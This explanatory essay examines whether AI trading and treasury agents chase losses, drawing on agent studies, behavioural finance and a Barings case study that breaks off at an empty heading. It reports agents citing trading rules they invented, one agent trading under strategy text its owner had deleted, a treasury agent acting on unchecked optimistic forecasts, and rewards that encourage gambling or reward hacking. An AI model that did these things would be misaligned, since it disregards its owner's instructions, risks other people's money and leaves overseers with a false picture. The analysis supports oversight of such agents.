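# Loss-chasing and doubling down in AI agents that trade or manage treasuries

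## What loss-chasing means for an agent that manages money

Loss-chasing means taking more risk because of an earlier loss, usually to win the money back. Gamblers do it, and some professional traders have done it with their employers' money. One was Nick Leeson, whose hidden and growing losses brought down Barings Bank in 1995. People now give software similar control over money. A trading agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model (a program trained to continue text), that decides on trades and places them. A treasury agent manages an organisation's cash, borrowing, hedges or reserves. Could either kind of agent, after losing money, behave as rogue traders did?

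*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 language-model agents were routinely holding and moving real money in public markets. Corporate treasuries have moved more slowly. Deutsche Bank's *Tech in corporate treasury* (2026) describes AI there as moving from experiment to active deployment, but Treasury News Network lists modest early uses: variance reports, exception queues, and payment of invoices that someone has already approved. It expects work on currency hedging to come later.

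*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that manage money, requires an agent to hold assets or payment credentials, plan and carry out transactions itself, do so without a person approving each one, and deal with outside systems such as exchanges. This excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules, which is a sensible distinction for loss-chasing too. If a bot is programmed to double its bet after every loss, anyone who reads the code can see that. A language model's response to a loss isn't fully specified in advance, because it depends on the model, the instructions, and whatever the prompt contains about the past.

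### One decision cycle of a trading agent

Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 ran in October 2025, shows a full cycle. Six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency contracts without human intervention, and their only goal was to maximise profit. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* prints the text that one of them, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, received on 19 October.

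Every two or three minutes, software sent the model a prompt containing prices, volumes, technical indicators and the state of the account. One prompt showed a total return of 2.59%, available cash of $8,308.94, an account value of $10,258.87, and one open position of 5,164 units of the cryptocurrency XRP, bought at $2.30 and trading near $2.40. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an order to buy 0.62 bitcoin, with one price at which to exit at a loss (a stop-loss) and another at which to take the profit. Software sent the order to the exchange, which filled it. Each later prompt also listed the bitcoin position.

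This account was in profit. In a losing account, the same fields would carry the loss into the next decision. A lower account value is a sound reason to trade smaller. The price the agent paid does not affect where the market goes next, but it is the reference point against which a position counts as "down", and a model instructed to maximise profit is given that number every few minutes.

Nof1 deliberately left out long conversation histories, but most designs add some form of memory, which gives past losses more ways to influence later trades. The agents in *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a test on live markets, record recent observations and the results of their own actions. In the simulated market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), whatever an agent writes to its memory in one period appears word for word in its next prompt. If it writes that it must recover an earlier loss, it will read that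 sentence again just before its next order. After three practice rounds, these agents also review their own trading and write rules for themselves.

Some agents also learn from one day to the next. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that trades a practice account at live prices. Every night it reviews the day's completed trades and price moves, writes lessons, and may propose changes to its own entry and stop rules. A bad day can therefore change the rules the agent trades under for weeks, long after the loss has stopped appearing in any prompt.

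An agent's memory can preserve false information. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same laboratory as the live-market record, reports that before launch, 57% of the agents' decisions to sell cited trading rules the agents had made up. Remembered decisions helped these rules persist. The share fell to 3% after the developers removed law-like wording and told the agents to treat past decisions as context, not precedent. Barton and colleagues describe an agent in the later live fleet that opened 31 of 32 positions under strategy text its owner had already deleted and was still citing that text three weeks later.

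For this reason *Agentic Trading*, a survey of the field by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), separates two stores that people often lump together as memory. One holds the true positions, balances and risk limits, and in their view only the trading environment should be able to write to it. The other is the model's running context, which holds its observations, reasoning and reflections. A loss appears as a number in the first store and as whatever the model wrote about it in the second.

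An agent may also take more risk after a loss because its owner told it to. *Operating-Layer Controls* describes a system in which software read the owner's latest risk settings and written strategy before every decision. If an owner turns up the risk after a bad week, the owner is chasing the loss and the agent is following instructions. The operating layer consists of the settings, prompts, tools, checks and order handling between instruction and trade. Without a record of it, a reviewer can't tell whether the owner or the agent escalated.

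### One decision cycle of a treasury agent

According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a treasury agent's ordinary work includes rebalancing cash between accounts, monitoring collateral, hedging, and responding when a lender or exchange demands more collateral. These tasks can recur quickly. *AI Agents for Cash Management in Payment Systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) describes a bank's cash manager who reviews queued payments, available money and likely incoming money, then decides what to pay now, what to delay, and how much collateral to tie up in exchange for central-bank funds. Given such choices, OpenAI's o3 model acted cautiously, holding back small payments in case an urgent one came. But the model only gave advice, and the scenarios were about managing payments rather than recovering a loss.

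*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem by using a slower, monthly cycle. It puts language models in charge of the finances of a simulated lending company with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent may check the cash balance, read the company's records, study the market and run a cash-flow projection. It then takes one action. It can close the books, which produces accurate accounts; ask investors or lenders for money; or do nothing. If a request succeeds, the money arrives one to six months later. Debt is easier to get than equity, but interest and repayments then reduce the company's cash in every later month.

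Past losses enter here as a lower cash balance and as the cost of any borrowing to cover them. They also enter through the projection, which rests on assumptions the agent supplies, so if the agent assumes a recovery, the projection will show one. In roughly this order, Qwen3.5-397B in one failed run formed an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records, reinforced it with repeated forecasts, never closed the books, and put off raising money until the cash had nearly run out. Failing to react to losses is the opposite of chasing them, but either can empty a treasury.

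### Drawdown, leverage, margin and liquidation

The equity of the XRP and bitcoin account is what would remain if the agent closed every position at current prices and repaid anything it owed. A loss on an open position is a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss when the agent closes the position. Paper losses reduce equity but don't appear in a tally of closed trades, so an agent that closes its winning positions and keeps its losing ones can show a list of profitable trades while the account shrinks.

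Drawdown is the fall in equity from its highest point so far:

drawdown = 1 − (equity now ÷ highest equity so far)

An account that grows from $10,000 to $12,000 and then drops to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25%, although it has lost only 10% of the starting money. *M3FT* (2026), a study of agents that trade crypto futures, reports the largest such fall over the whole test. It also gives the usual formula for leverage:

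leverage = total size of all positions ÷ equity

The formula adds up position sizes regardless of direction, so a bet on a falling price counts the same as a bet on a rising one. The XRP position was worth $12,387 against equity of $10,259, a leverage of 1.2. The bitcoin order added about $67,000 and raised the account's leverage to roughly 7.7.

The order's "leverage" field was set to 20, which means the account had to post margin, or security, equal to a twentieth of that one position's size. This setting can differ widely from the ratio of position size to equity. In Barton and colleagues' live fleet, the median leverage setting was 5.0, while the median ratio of position size to equity was 0.096. Anyone who monitors only the setting will miss an agent that keeps it constant but buys ten times as much.

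When losses eat into the margin, a broker may issue a margin call, a demand for more money. If the margin no longer covers the losses, the broker or exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called liquidation. The XRP position, with its leverage set to 8, had about $1,485 of margin behind it and a liquidation price of $2.07, 10% below the purchase price. A fall of 3.75% would have liquidated the bitcoin position.

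### Four things that look alike

After a loss, an account's record may show bigger bets, bigger positions, old losing positions still open, or higher leverage. These have different causes, and only some involve a decision to take more risk.

**Raising the stake after a loss.** In strict doubling down, an agent doubles its stake after each loss, so that a single win recovers everything and leaves a profit equal to the first stake. Suppose an agent with $1,000,000 begins by staking $10,000 on an even bet. It has a 1 in 64 chance of losing six times in a row, which would lose it $630,000. The next stake would have to be $640,000, but the agent would have only $370,000 left. Each new bet can be unrelated to the last, so a check on individual positions can miss this behaviour.

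**Adding to a losing position.** The agent buys more of an asset whose price has fallen. Someone who buys 100 shares at $10 and another 100 at $8 has paid an average of $9, so the price now has to rise 12.5% for them to break even, instead of 25%. But each further $1 fall in the price costs them $200 instead of $100.

Investors sometimes plan in advance to buy in steps as the price drops, up to a fixed limit. A plan made before the loss is not loss-chasing, but the limit has to work. Zhang reports that one of AllPath's strategies contained such a ladder of purchases for shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Its caps used percentages while the strategy's target used decimals, so the condition for buying more was "weight below 12". A full portfolio has a weight of 1, so the cap could never stop a purchase. The agent's own nightly review found the mistake, and the operator approved the correction.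 If nobody had noticed, the ladder could have kept buying as the price fell, even though the agent had not changed its plan.

**Refusing to close a losing position** is half of the disposition effect, human investors' habit of selling winners early and keeping losers. The position does not grow, and the agent may place no order at all. Holding is also often right. In Alpha Arena, Claude kept its bitcoin position through 443 consecutive evaluations because the price had reached neither of its exits, and it closed at a profit. Holding is suspicious when the agent wrote down an exit price, the market reached it, and the agent then moved it. AllPath's automatic revisions moved four stop-losses closer to the market price and five further away. Zhang does not separate the losing positions from the winning ones, which would be needed to tell whether the agent was avoiding closing losers.

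Leverage can rise by itself. Suppose an agent has $1,000,000 of equity and holds a $2,000,000 position. The price falls by 5%, and the agent then buys $800,000 more with borrowed money.

| | Equity | Position | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 2.00 |
| After the 5% fall | $900,000 | $1,900,000 | 2.11 |
| After buying $800,000 more | $900,000 | $2,700,000 | 3.00 |

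The fall takes $100,000 off both the equity and the position, but that is a tenth of the equity and only a twentieth of the position, so leverage rises even though the agent places no order. In general, if leverage is L and the price changes by a fraction r, an agent that bought in the hope of a rise and then does nothing ends up with leverage of L(1 + r) ÷ (1 + Lr). The same 5% fall leaves leverage unchanged if it starts at 1, but raises it to 6.33 if it starts at 5.

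The market caused 0.11 of the total rise from 2.00 to 3.00, and the agent chose the other 0.89. Escalation means the chosen part, a rise in risk after losses that comes from the agent's own orders, whatever the motive. This definition leaves open whether a language model feels anything about losing. The baseline is slightly awkward because the fall raises leverage even if the agent does nothing. To stay at 2.00, the agent would have had to sell $100,000 of its position.

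Leverage also doesn't measure all of the risk. An agent that sells a stable asset and puts the same sum into a volatile one raises its risk without changing its leverage ratio.

### The rogue-trader pattern

A trader who only bets more after a loss soon runs out of money or is stopped by a manager. The disasters happened only when traders also hid what they were doing and had access to more funds. Evidence about AI agents has to address escalation, concealment and access to funds separately, because an agent can easily show one without the others.

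Concealment means that the people in charge receive a false or incomplete picture of the losses. They can check for it by comparing the agent's reports with the exchange's or bank's records. A mismatch does not prove that the agent intended to hide anything, because a software fault can also cause one. During AllPath's run, a broker's reply arrived without an order number, and a fault led the system to log trades as submitted that had never existed. The operator found out by reading the journal, but a careless owner would have been misled just as if the agent had lied.

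An agent's access to more funds determines how far it can escalate. In the doubling example, the rule fails when the money runs out, so someone who can get more money can keep following it. The trading agents in *Operating-Layer Controls* could swap tokens inside a vault that the owner had filled, but they could not withdraw funds or change their own settings. By contrast, the finance chief in the simulation by Han and colleagues can ask for new debt or equity in any month, because raising money is part of the job.

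## Why people take more risk after losses, and how often they do

### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose a player with 127 units of money bets on a fair coin, starting with 1 unit and doubling the stake after every loss. The stakes run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, which add up to exactly 127, so the player can afford seven bets. The first win ends the round with a profit of 1 unit. Only seven losses in a row empty the account, and the chance of that is 1 in 128. The average result of a round is therefore

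(127/128 × 1) − (1/128 × 127) = 0

Doubling leaves the odds exactly as they were and packs all the losses into one rare event.

If the player sets aside each unit won and starts every round with 127 units, the chance of surviving 100 rounds is (127/128)¹⁰⁰, or about 46%, so the chance of ruin is about 54%. Players who haven't been ruined have won every round, and after 50 rounds that describes about two players in three. An owner who sees only the results of finished rounds can't tell them from skilled players. The individual bets reveal more, because one round in 64 reaches the 64-unit stake.

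With 255 units, the player can afford an eighth bet, which cuts the chance of ruin over 100 rounds to 32% but raises the loss to 255 units.

Brown, Gallagher and colleagues (2004), in *Double or Nothing*, simulated a year of doubling, in which a trader borrowed to buy more of a share index after each fall. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility of returns. Over all outcomes, the doubler's ratio was 0.05, against 0.70 for holding the index. But 99.61% of doublers got through the year without losing more than twice their starting position, and those survivors had a ratio of 1.96, against 0.71 for the index in the same conditions. Anyone who judges traders on one year's figures will therefore usually rank the doubler well above the index. The researchers also thought Leeson's trading at Barings fitted the doubling pattern.

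### Stakes that follow wealth, and sound reasons to buy more

Kelly betting, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, lowers the stake after a loss instead of doubling it. The bettor stakes the fraction of current wealth that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, that fraction is 2p − 1. With a 55% chance of winning, a bettor with 127 units stakes 12.7, then 11.4 after one loss. After seven straight losses, the bettor still has about 61 units and stakes about 6. On a fair coin the fraction is zero, so a Kelly bettor would not play the doubling game.

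The stake depends on the odds and the money left, not on how the bettor came to have that amount. Someone who has fallen from 127 units to 61 places the same bet as someone who has risen from 30 to 61, whereas a loss-chaser's bet depends on the loss.

Even so, a rule of this kind can require buying more of something that has dropped. Suppose an investor has $100 and keeps 60% of it in shares and the rest in cash. If shares fall by 20%, the investor has $48 in shares and $88 in total. Returning to 60% means holding $52.80 in shares, so the investor buys $4.80 more. This purchase, called rebalancing, adds to a losing position, but it only restores leverage to the 0.60 it had before the fall, and the investor ends up with less money in shares than at the start.

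With borrowed money, the same rule means selling after a price fall. If f is the target leverage and the price changes by a fraction r, the order needed for each dollar of starting equity is f(f − 1)r. After a fall, this order is a purchase when f is below 1 and a sale when f is above 1. A trader with a leverage of 2 who buys after a fall is therefore not rebalancing to a fixed target.

Buying more also makes sense if the price tends to return to some level. Suppose there is good evidence that a share is worth $10 and will return to that price within a year. A buyer expects to make 5.3% at $9.50 and 11.1% at $9.00. For investments, the Kelly fraction is roughly the expected return above cash divided by the variance of returns, so if the variance stays the same, the right position about doubles. The loss on the way down reduces the money available to invest, but by a much smaller proportion.

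A falling price is some evidence that the share is worth less than the buyer's estimate of $10, and a buyer who has just lost money has a motive to ignore that evidence. One useful check is whether someone with the same wealth and no previous position would buy the share.

### Prospect theory and the pull of breaking even

The best-known explanation of why people take more risk after losses is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as levels of wealth. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before.

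Tversky and Kahneman fitted a curve in 1992 on which losing $200 hurts about 1.84 times as much as losing $100. Suppose someone is down $100 and can flip a coin to win or lose another $100. If the hurt of losing $100 counts as 1, stopping gives a certain 1, while flipping gives an even chance of 0 or 1.84, which averages 0.92, so the flip looks better. (This leaves out the theory's treatment of probabilities.) The same person would have refused the flip before the first loss, because on that curve winning $100 pleases less than half as much as losing $100 hurts.

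*Closing a mental account* (Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2020) uses a simpler model to explain why people bet to break even. A person keeps a running mental account of a series of bets. Losses and winnings that recover earlier losses get the same weight, which is above 1, while winnings beyond the break-even point get a weight of 1. Suppose the higher weight is 2 and an even-money bet has a 55% chance of winning. Someone whose account stands at zero stakes nothing, because a possible loss counts twice as much as a possible gain. For someone who is 10 down, the best stake is exactly 10, the amount they need to win to break even.

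However, theory alone doesn't settle whether people take more or less risk after losses. Barberis, Huang and Santos proposed in 2001 that a loss hurts more when it follows another loss, which implies that people should take less risk after losing. Merkle and colleagues built on this model but dropped that assumption, because people in experiments had taken more risk after a run of losses.

### Rewards that leave out part of the loss

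An agent with no feelings about losing will still chase losses if its reward leaves some of them out. Suppose an agent is 10 down and its reward is its final profit, with any final loss counted as zero. It can stop or take a gamble with a 40% chance of gaining 20 and a 60% chance of losing 20. Its reward is 0 if it stops, but gambling gives it a 40% chance of finishing 10 ahead, so its expected reward is 4. The gamble loses 4 on average, so the agent's owner, who bears the whole loss, would on average end up 14 down instead of 10. Economists call the agent's position limited liability.

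The same choice comes out differently under other rewards:

| What the agent, now 10 down, receives | Expected reward if it stops | Expected reward if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| The final result, profit or loss | −10 | −14 |
| Final profit, with a loss counted as zero | 0 | 4 |
| 1 point for reaching a target of +5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 point for beating a rival who stands at +5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gains and losses from now on, with 100 left to lose | 0 | −4 |
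| Gains and losses from now on, with 10 left to lose | 0 | 2 |

Profit targets and leaderboard ranks both encourage an agent that is behind to take more risk, because missing the target by 30 is no worse than missing it by 1. They also make an agent that is ahead more cautious than its owner might like. A plain reward for profit and loss doesn't encourage extra risk after losses until the account is nearly empty.

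*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the case of the nearly empty account. Its agent has a budget b and must stop for good when the budget reaches zero. If an action brings a gain or loss of R, the agent receives the larger of R and −b, and others bear any loss beyond b. The action's value combines this limited-loss reward, which encourages risk, with the reward the agent can earn later if it survives, which encourages caution.

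One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience. A moderate answer gains 10 with a probability of 90% and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer gains 10 with a probability of 95% and loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant can lose at most 10, so the averages become 8 and 9 and it chooses the detailed answer. With the same answers and odds, the moderate answer is better at budgets above 50 and the detailed one at budgets below 50.

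If many rounds remain, survival is worth more, which can outweigh the attraction of the gamble. So theory predicts the worst behaviour from an agent that has lost most of its money and is close to the end of its task. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages investments and is not liable for debts after a bankruptcy, while its owner may have to pay them.

All this assumes that the agent maximises its reward. A language model prompted to "maximise profit" may not behave that way. The assumption is safer when developers train the agent on trading results by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn higher rewards more likely. According to Xia and colleagues, developers of trading agents use reinforcement learning for tasks such as rebalancing and order execution, where decisions come in sequence and feedback is delayed.

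A badly chosen reward can also produce the opposite of loss-chasing. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) describes a market maker, a trader that continuously offers to buy and to sell, whose reward was its realised profit. The agent mostly stopped trading and repeatedly earned a reward of zero, probably by quoting prices that nobody wanted. Because realised profit omits paper losses, the reward could instead have taught the agent to keep losing positions open. With an added penalty for holding a large inventory and little cash, it traded and earned consistently more.

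*Trading-R1* (2025) trains a language model to give one of five verdicts on a share, from strong sell to strong buy, and scores each verdict by how the share then performs against the market. The score for a right call is capped, and wrong calls lose more points than right ones gain. Earlier results don't affect the score, so the model can't improve it by trying to recover past losses. But the penalty is also capped, so beyond a certain point a worse result doesn't lower the score any further.

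Srivastava and Aryan (2025) warn in *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* that a reward built on a single measure, such as total return, can encourage reward hacking, where an agent scores well in ways the designer didn't intend. They propose a weighted mixture of measures that includes downside risk. None of these three designs uses a profit target or a rank. ContestTrade does rank its agents. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic trading systems, it lowers the rank of agents that perform poorly, but only after the losses have happened. That would encourage gambling only if the agents knew their rank and acted to improve it.

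### What traders, students and funds did

*Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* (Coval and Shumway, 2005) compared the morning results of proprietary traders at the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures exchange, with the risk they took the same afternoon. Traders who had lost money in the morning regularly took above-average risk in the afternoon to recover it. In doing so, they bought at higher prices and sold at lower prices than those that had prevailed before. Other traders seemed able to tell these trades from ones based on real information, which suggests the losing traders had not just spotted good opportunities. But Merkle and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Frino and co-authors that found the opposite in a similar setting.

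Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that earlier studies disagreed so much because people take more risk after a paper loss and less after a realised one. In his main experiment, people could stake up to $2 on each of four throws of a die, with one chance in six of getting back seven times the stake. After the third throw, half of them settled up, and those who had lost handed over the cash. The others were only told how they stood. Among the 53 people who had lost all three times, those with paper losses raised their stake by $0.23 on the last throw, while those who had paid up cut theirs by $0.15.

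Merkle and colleagues repeated the experiment in euros with 203 people, 115 of whom had lost money by the end of the third throw. As in the first experiment, people who had paid their losses staked less, this time by €0.12. People with paper losses staked only €0.04 more, so the loss-chasing failed to replicate. The gap between the two groups shrank to €0.16, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in eight. Pooling the data from both experiments still gives a clear gap of 0.24.

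They then changed the lottery while keeping its average payoff the same. They found no significant difference between paper and realised losses when the lottery offered an even chance of getting back 2.33 times the stake, or five chances in six of getting back 1.4 times. A small stake can recover a large loss only on the original lottery. Among 22 people with paper losses on the even-chance lottery, those who could still break even raised their stakes slightly while the others reduced theirs, though with so few people this may be chance. The effect in people therefore seems to occur only with long-shot payoffs. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) gave language models similar choices, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern.

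Real money can also reverse escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a failing choice because one has already invested in it. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, asked people to decide whether to continue a project after an initial investment. People showed this bias in imaginary scenarios, but when they had to invest real money, a larger initial investment made them less likely to continue.

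Large funds cut risk after losses and raised it slightly after gains in O'Connell and Teo's (2009) *Institutional Investors, Past Performance, and Dynamic Loss Aversion*. The response to losses was stronger and lasted longer. The study used currency trades recorded between 1994 and 2002 by State Street, a bank that holds assets for investment funds, and followed 512 of the larger funds, with average holdings of about $145 million each. The funds were also marginally quicker to close losing positions than winning ones (23.3% against 23.0%), which is the reverse of the disposition effect.

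The effect is modest in dollars, though O'Connell and Teo describe the cuts as aggressive. A week that was one standard deviation, or $3.4 million, better than expected led a fund to add about $960,000 of currency over the next four weeks, less than 1% of average holdings. The estimate does not distinguish between gains and losses.

Were the managers choosing to cut, or did something force them? O'Connell and Teo tested several possibilities:

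- If the funds were short of margin or capital, a loss on the yen should have made them reduce other currencies as well, and it didn't.
- Stop-loss rules would make funds react only to large losses, but they reacted to small ones too.
- Hedging of foreign shares and bonds can't be the reason, because the pattern was also strong in funds that held only currencies.

The margin test doesn't rule out risk limits set separately for each currency. Such a limit would have forced managers to cut their position in one currency without affecting their positions in others, so some of the caution may have come from the funds' rules rather than their managers.

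Brown and colleagues looked for doubling in the daily trades of 40 successful Australian share funds between 1995 and 2002. They tested whether each fund bought more of a share as its losses on that share grew, and sold once the position had passed its previous high. Six funds, or 15%, traded in a way that the researchers could not distinguish from doubling. These six also had some of the best performance figures in the sample, as the simulation would predict for doublers who have been lucky so far. Rebalancing did not explain the trades, because the difference between each holding's proportion of the portfolio and its recent average accounted for little of the buying and selling.

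In all six funds, the managers earned an annual performance bonus and owned no significant stake in the fund. Managers owned such a stake in half of the other funds. This pattern is consistent with the incentives created by limited liability, but six funds is a small sample, and the authors call the evidence suggestive in their draft paper. The sample also includes only successful funds that chose to take part. It would exclude a fund that had doubled down and collapsed, so the true share may be higher than 15%.

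### Why the findings differ

Imas's distinction explains only some of the disagreement. O'Connell and Teo valued every position at current prices each day, so their losses included paper losses, and the funds still cut risk. O'Connell and Teo attributed this to the fact that fund managers invest other people's money and often have a public record to protect, while the Chicago traders traded for themselves. In support, they found that the funds reacted more strongly to losses later in the calendar year, when a bad result would soon become an embarrassment.

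But the Australian managers also looked after other people's money, and some of them doubled down. Their annual bonuses may be part of the reason, since a bonus rewards a good year and doesn't take money back after a bad one, but other funds in the sample paid similar bonuses and showed no sign of doubling down. The managers also doubled down on individual shares and not on the fund's total holding of shares, where it would have done more to lift the overall result. Brown and colleagues suggest that people judge one position at a time, or that members of a team each try to improve their own figures.

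The findings conflict partly because they cover different lengths of time. O'Connell and Teo cite earlier research in which fund managers who did badly in the first half of a year took more risk in the second half, while O'Connell and Teo's own results cover days and weeks. A manager could easily reduce positions the week after a loss and still take more risk in the autumn to recover the year's losses.

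An average can also hide the few people who matter most. If 500 funds cut risk a little after losses and a dozen doubled down, the average would still show caution. Brown and colleagues could find six doublers because they analysed each fund separately. A cautious temperament also offers little protection. In *Loss-Averse Preferences, Performance, and Career Success of Institutional Investors*, Bodnaruk and Simonov (2016) surveyed mutual fund managers to measure how strongly they disliked losses. The managers who disliked losses most held portfolios with less downside risk, but they also raised their risk more after poor performance and were more prone to the disposition effect.

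## Barings: how one trader's losses grew and came to light

Two official inquiries reconstructed what Nick Leeson did at Barings, a London merchant bank founded in 1762. The Board of Banking Supervision produced the *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), and inspectors for Singapore's finance ministry wrote a separate report. The amounts are well established, but Leeson's motives are less so. He declined to help the British inquiry, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer told Parliament that the Board could not determine why he had done it (Hansard, 1995).

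### How the losses grew

Barings' Singapore subsidiary began trading on the local futures exchange, SIMEX, on 1 July 1992, with Leeson in charge of both the trading and the paperwork. A futures contract fixes a price today for a purchase or sale at a later date. Leeson's official business became arbitrage, buying futures on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on one exchange and selling them on another where the price was slightly higher. This carries little risk because a gain on one side offsets any loss on the other.

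Brown and Steenbeek's *Doubling* recounts that Leeson opened account 88888 on 3 July. He described it as an error account, which brokers use to hold mistaken trades until they close them the same day. Around 8 July he had the software changed to leave the account out of the reports on trading activity. He was therefore hiding trades within a week of opening the account, before he had any large loss.

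In his memoir, which Brown and Steenbeek quote, Leeson says he was "determined to win back the losses" in 1993. He kept doubling his position until a rising market in July turned a £6 million loss into a profit, and the following Monday he was using the account again. The recovery may have been less complete than he remembered. In *Derivatives Debacles*, Kuprianov (1995) writes that the hidden loss was £2 million at the end of 1992 and stayed there until October 1993, when it began to rise sharply.

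The case study *Not Just One Man* reproduces the Board's comparison of the profits Leeson reported with his actual results:

| Period | Reported profit | Actual result | Total hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

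During 1994 Leeson also sold large numbers of straddles, which are pairs of options on the Nikkei. The seller receives a fee immediately but loses money if the index later moves far in either direction. The fees made the hidden account look better, but the straddles added a new risk. By the start of 1995 he had sold about 71,000 options and needed the index to stay roughly between 19,000 and 20,000.

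An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995. The Nikkei ended that week at 18,950, and on Friday 20 January Leeson bought 10,814 futures contracts, betting that the index would rise. On Monday the Nikkei fell to 17,950. By 27 January he held 27,158 contracts, and by 22 February he held 60,846. Each contract gained or lost ¥500 per index point, so a 1,000-point fall would have cost ¥5.4 billion on 10,814 contracts and ¥30.4 billion on 60,846. He also sold about 28,000 Japanese government bond futures, betting that interest rates would rise.

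It isn't clear whether Leeson thought the market had overreacted or was trying to push the index up to rescue his options, but either way he was escalating. He wasn't hedging the options, because a hedge would have required him to sell futures.

For a short time it seemed to work, as the index recovered by more than 1,000 points. Kuprianov puts the total loss on 6 February at £253 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) reports that at one point in early February Leeson had recovered all the year's losses. The Singapore inspectors thought that Barings could probably have survived if someone had stopped him by the end of January.

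Most of the losses came in the last two weeks of February, when all his markets moved against him, and a quarter of the eventual total came on a single day. The loss was £827 million on 27 February and reached £927 million once all the positions were closed. The group's recorded capital was about £350 million.

### Was Leeson doubling?

Brown and Steenbeek first looked for doubling in public exchange data. If a very large trader buys more after each loss, the exchange should be busier the day after a loss than the day after a gain. They compared the number of Nikkei futures traded in Singapore each day with the previous day's return on the Nikkei minus the return on Japanese government bond futures, a rough measure of how Leeson's bets had done. They did this separately for days after gains and days after losses, in three periods of about 75 trading days.

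From November 1994 until the collapse, each percentage point of loss on this measure was followed by about 4,400 extra contracts the next day. Average daily volume was about 20,000 contracts before the earthquake and 35,000 after it. The researchers found no reliable link in the four months before November, and a weaker link after Leeson had gone. Trading in the bond futures showed no sign of doubling.

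This evidence is weaker than it looks. Volume also rose after gains, by about 3,200 contracts per percentage point, although that figure could be due to chance. The researchers tested whether the slopes for gains and losses differed, but they would also differ if people traded more after any large price move, and this period includes the earthquake. Total volume also doesn't show who traded, or whether they were building a position or closing one. Brown and Steenbeek conclude from these data only that "someone, probably Leeson" was doubling.

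The Singapore inspectors' daily record of account 88888 is much better evidence. Brown and Steenbeek used it to follow Leeson's positions from 26 January 1995. His combined Nikkei and bond position grew as the losses mounted. He made modest sales only when the account was ahead of its 26 January level.

The record covers only the final month, and losses and position size affected each other, because a bigger position in a falling market also produces bigger losses. The record shows that Leeson kept adding to his position as he lost money, but not that he was strictly doubling down, since his holding of Nikkei futures took almost four weeks to double after 27 January.

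### Why the controls failed

Leeson ran the office that recorded, confirmed and settled his own trades, so he could change the prices afterwards. On 23 January 1995, account 88888 bought 3,000 contracts from Barings' arbitrage account at 17,810. His staff then recorded an average price of 18,815, which moved about ¥1.5 billion of profit into the arbitrage account and left account 88888 with an equal loss. In one week, such changes gave the arbitrage account a net ¥2.2 billion of false profit.

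He also had to hide the account's balance from auditors. According to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand* (2003), a summary of a High Court judgment, false entries brought the balance to zero at the end of most months from February 1993, and his office reversed them the next day.

The judge thought Leeson's double role was normal for a small broker in Singapore and added little risk in 1992 and 1993. But by December 1994 Barings was the second-largest trader on the exchange, so the comparison with a small broker no longer applied.

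**London sent money without checking what it was for.** Leeson could falsify Barings' records, but he still had to pay the exchange cash when his positions lost money. At first he used customers' surplus margin and the option fees. By early 1994 these weren't enough, and he began asking London for dollars without linking the requests to particular customers. Funding from London and Tokyo reached $354 million by the end of 1994, and another $835 million followed in the first two months of 1995.

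Leeson gave Barings' London office plausible explanations for his requests for money. He said that arbitrage required margin on two exchanges and that clients in other time zones couldn't pay on the day the exchange required the money. But the London office could have put his reported positions into standard margin software, which would have shown that he was asking for far too much.

Even the direction of the payments was suspicious. Barings' managers believed that Leeson had sold about 30,000 more Nikkei contracts in Singapore than he had bought, a position that gains when the index falls. The Singapore office would still have needed to post some margin, but the exchange should have been paying the office as the Nikkei fell. Instead, Leeson was asking London for more money.

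Managers in London generally believed they were lending the money to clients. On that view, Barings had lent clients more than £300 million to trade while holding only about £31 million of their collateral. Hansard records that the credit committee never formally reviewed these loans. Barings had set no limit on them, per client or in total. The Singapore office had only one outside client of its own.

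This makes funding requests an especially useful warning sign. A trader who invents profits and hides positions still needs cash to cover the losses, and whoever supplies it can ask which position it is for.

**Nobody questioned the profits.** In 1994 the group that included Leeson's business made five times its planned profit, supposedly from trades with almost no risk. If such easy profits had existed, larger competitors would have pursued them too. Senior managers didn't know which trades the money came from. Most assumed it was Nikkei arbitrage, but reported profits were $7.4 million from Nikkei arbitrage and $37.5 million from bond arbitrage. Instead of investigating, they proposed to pay Leeson a $720,000 bonus.

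Managers also disagreed about who supervised him. Because they thought his positions cancelled out, they put no limit on the size of each side.

### The warnings, in order

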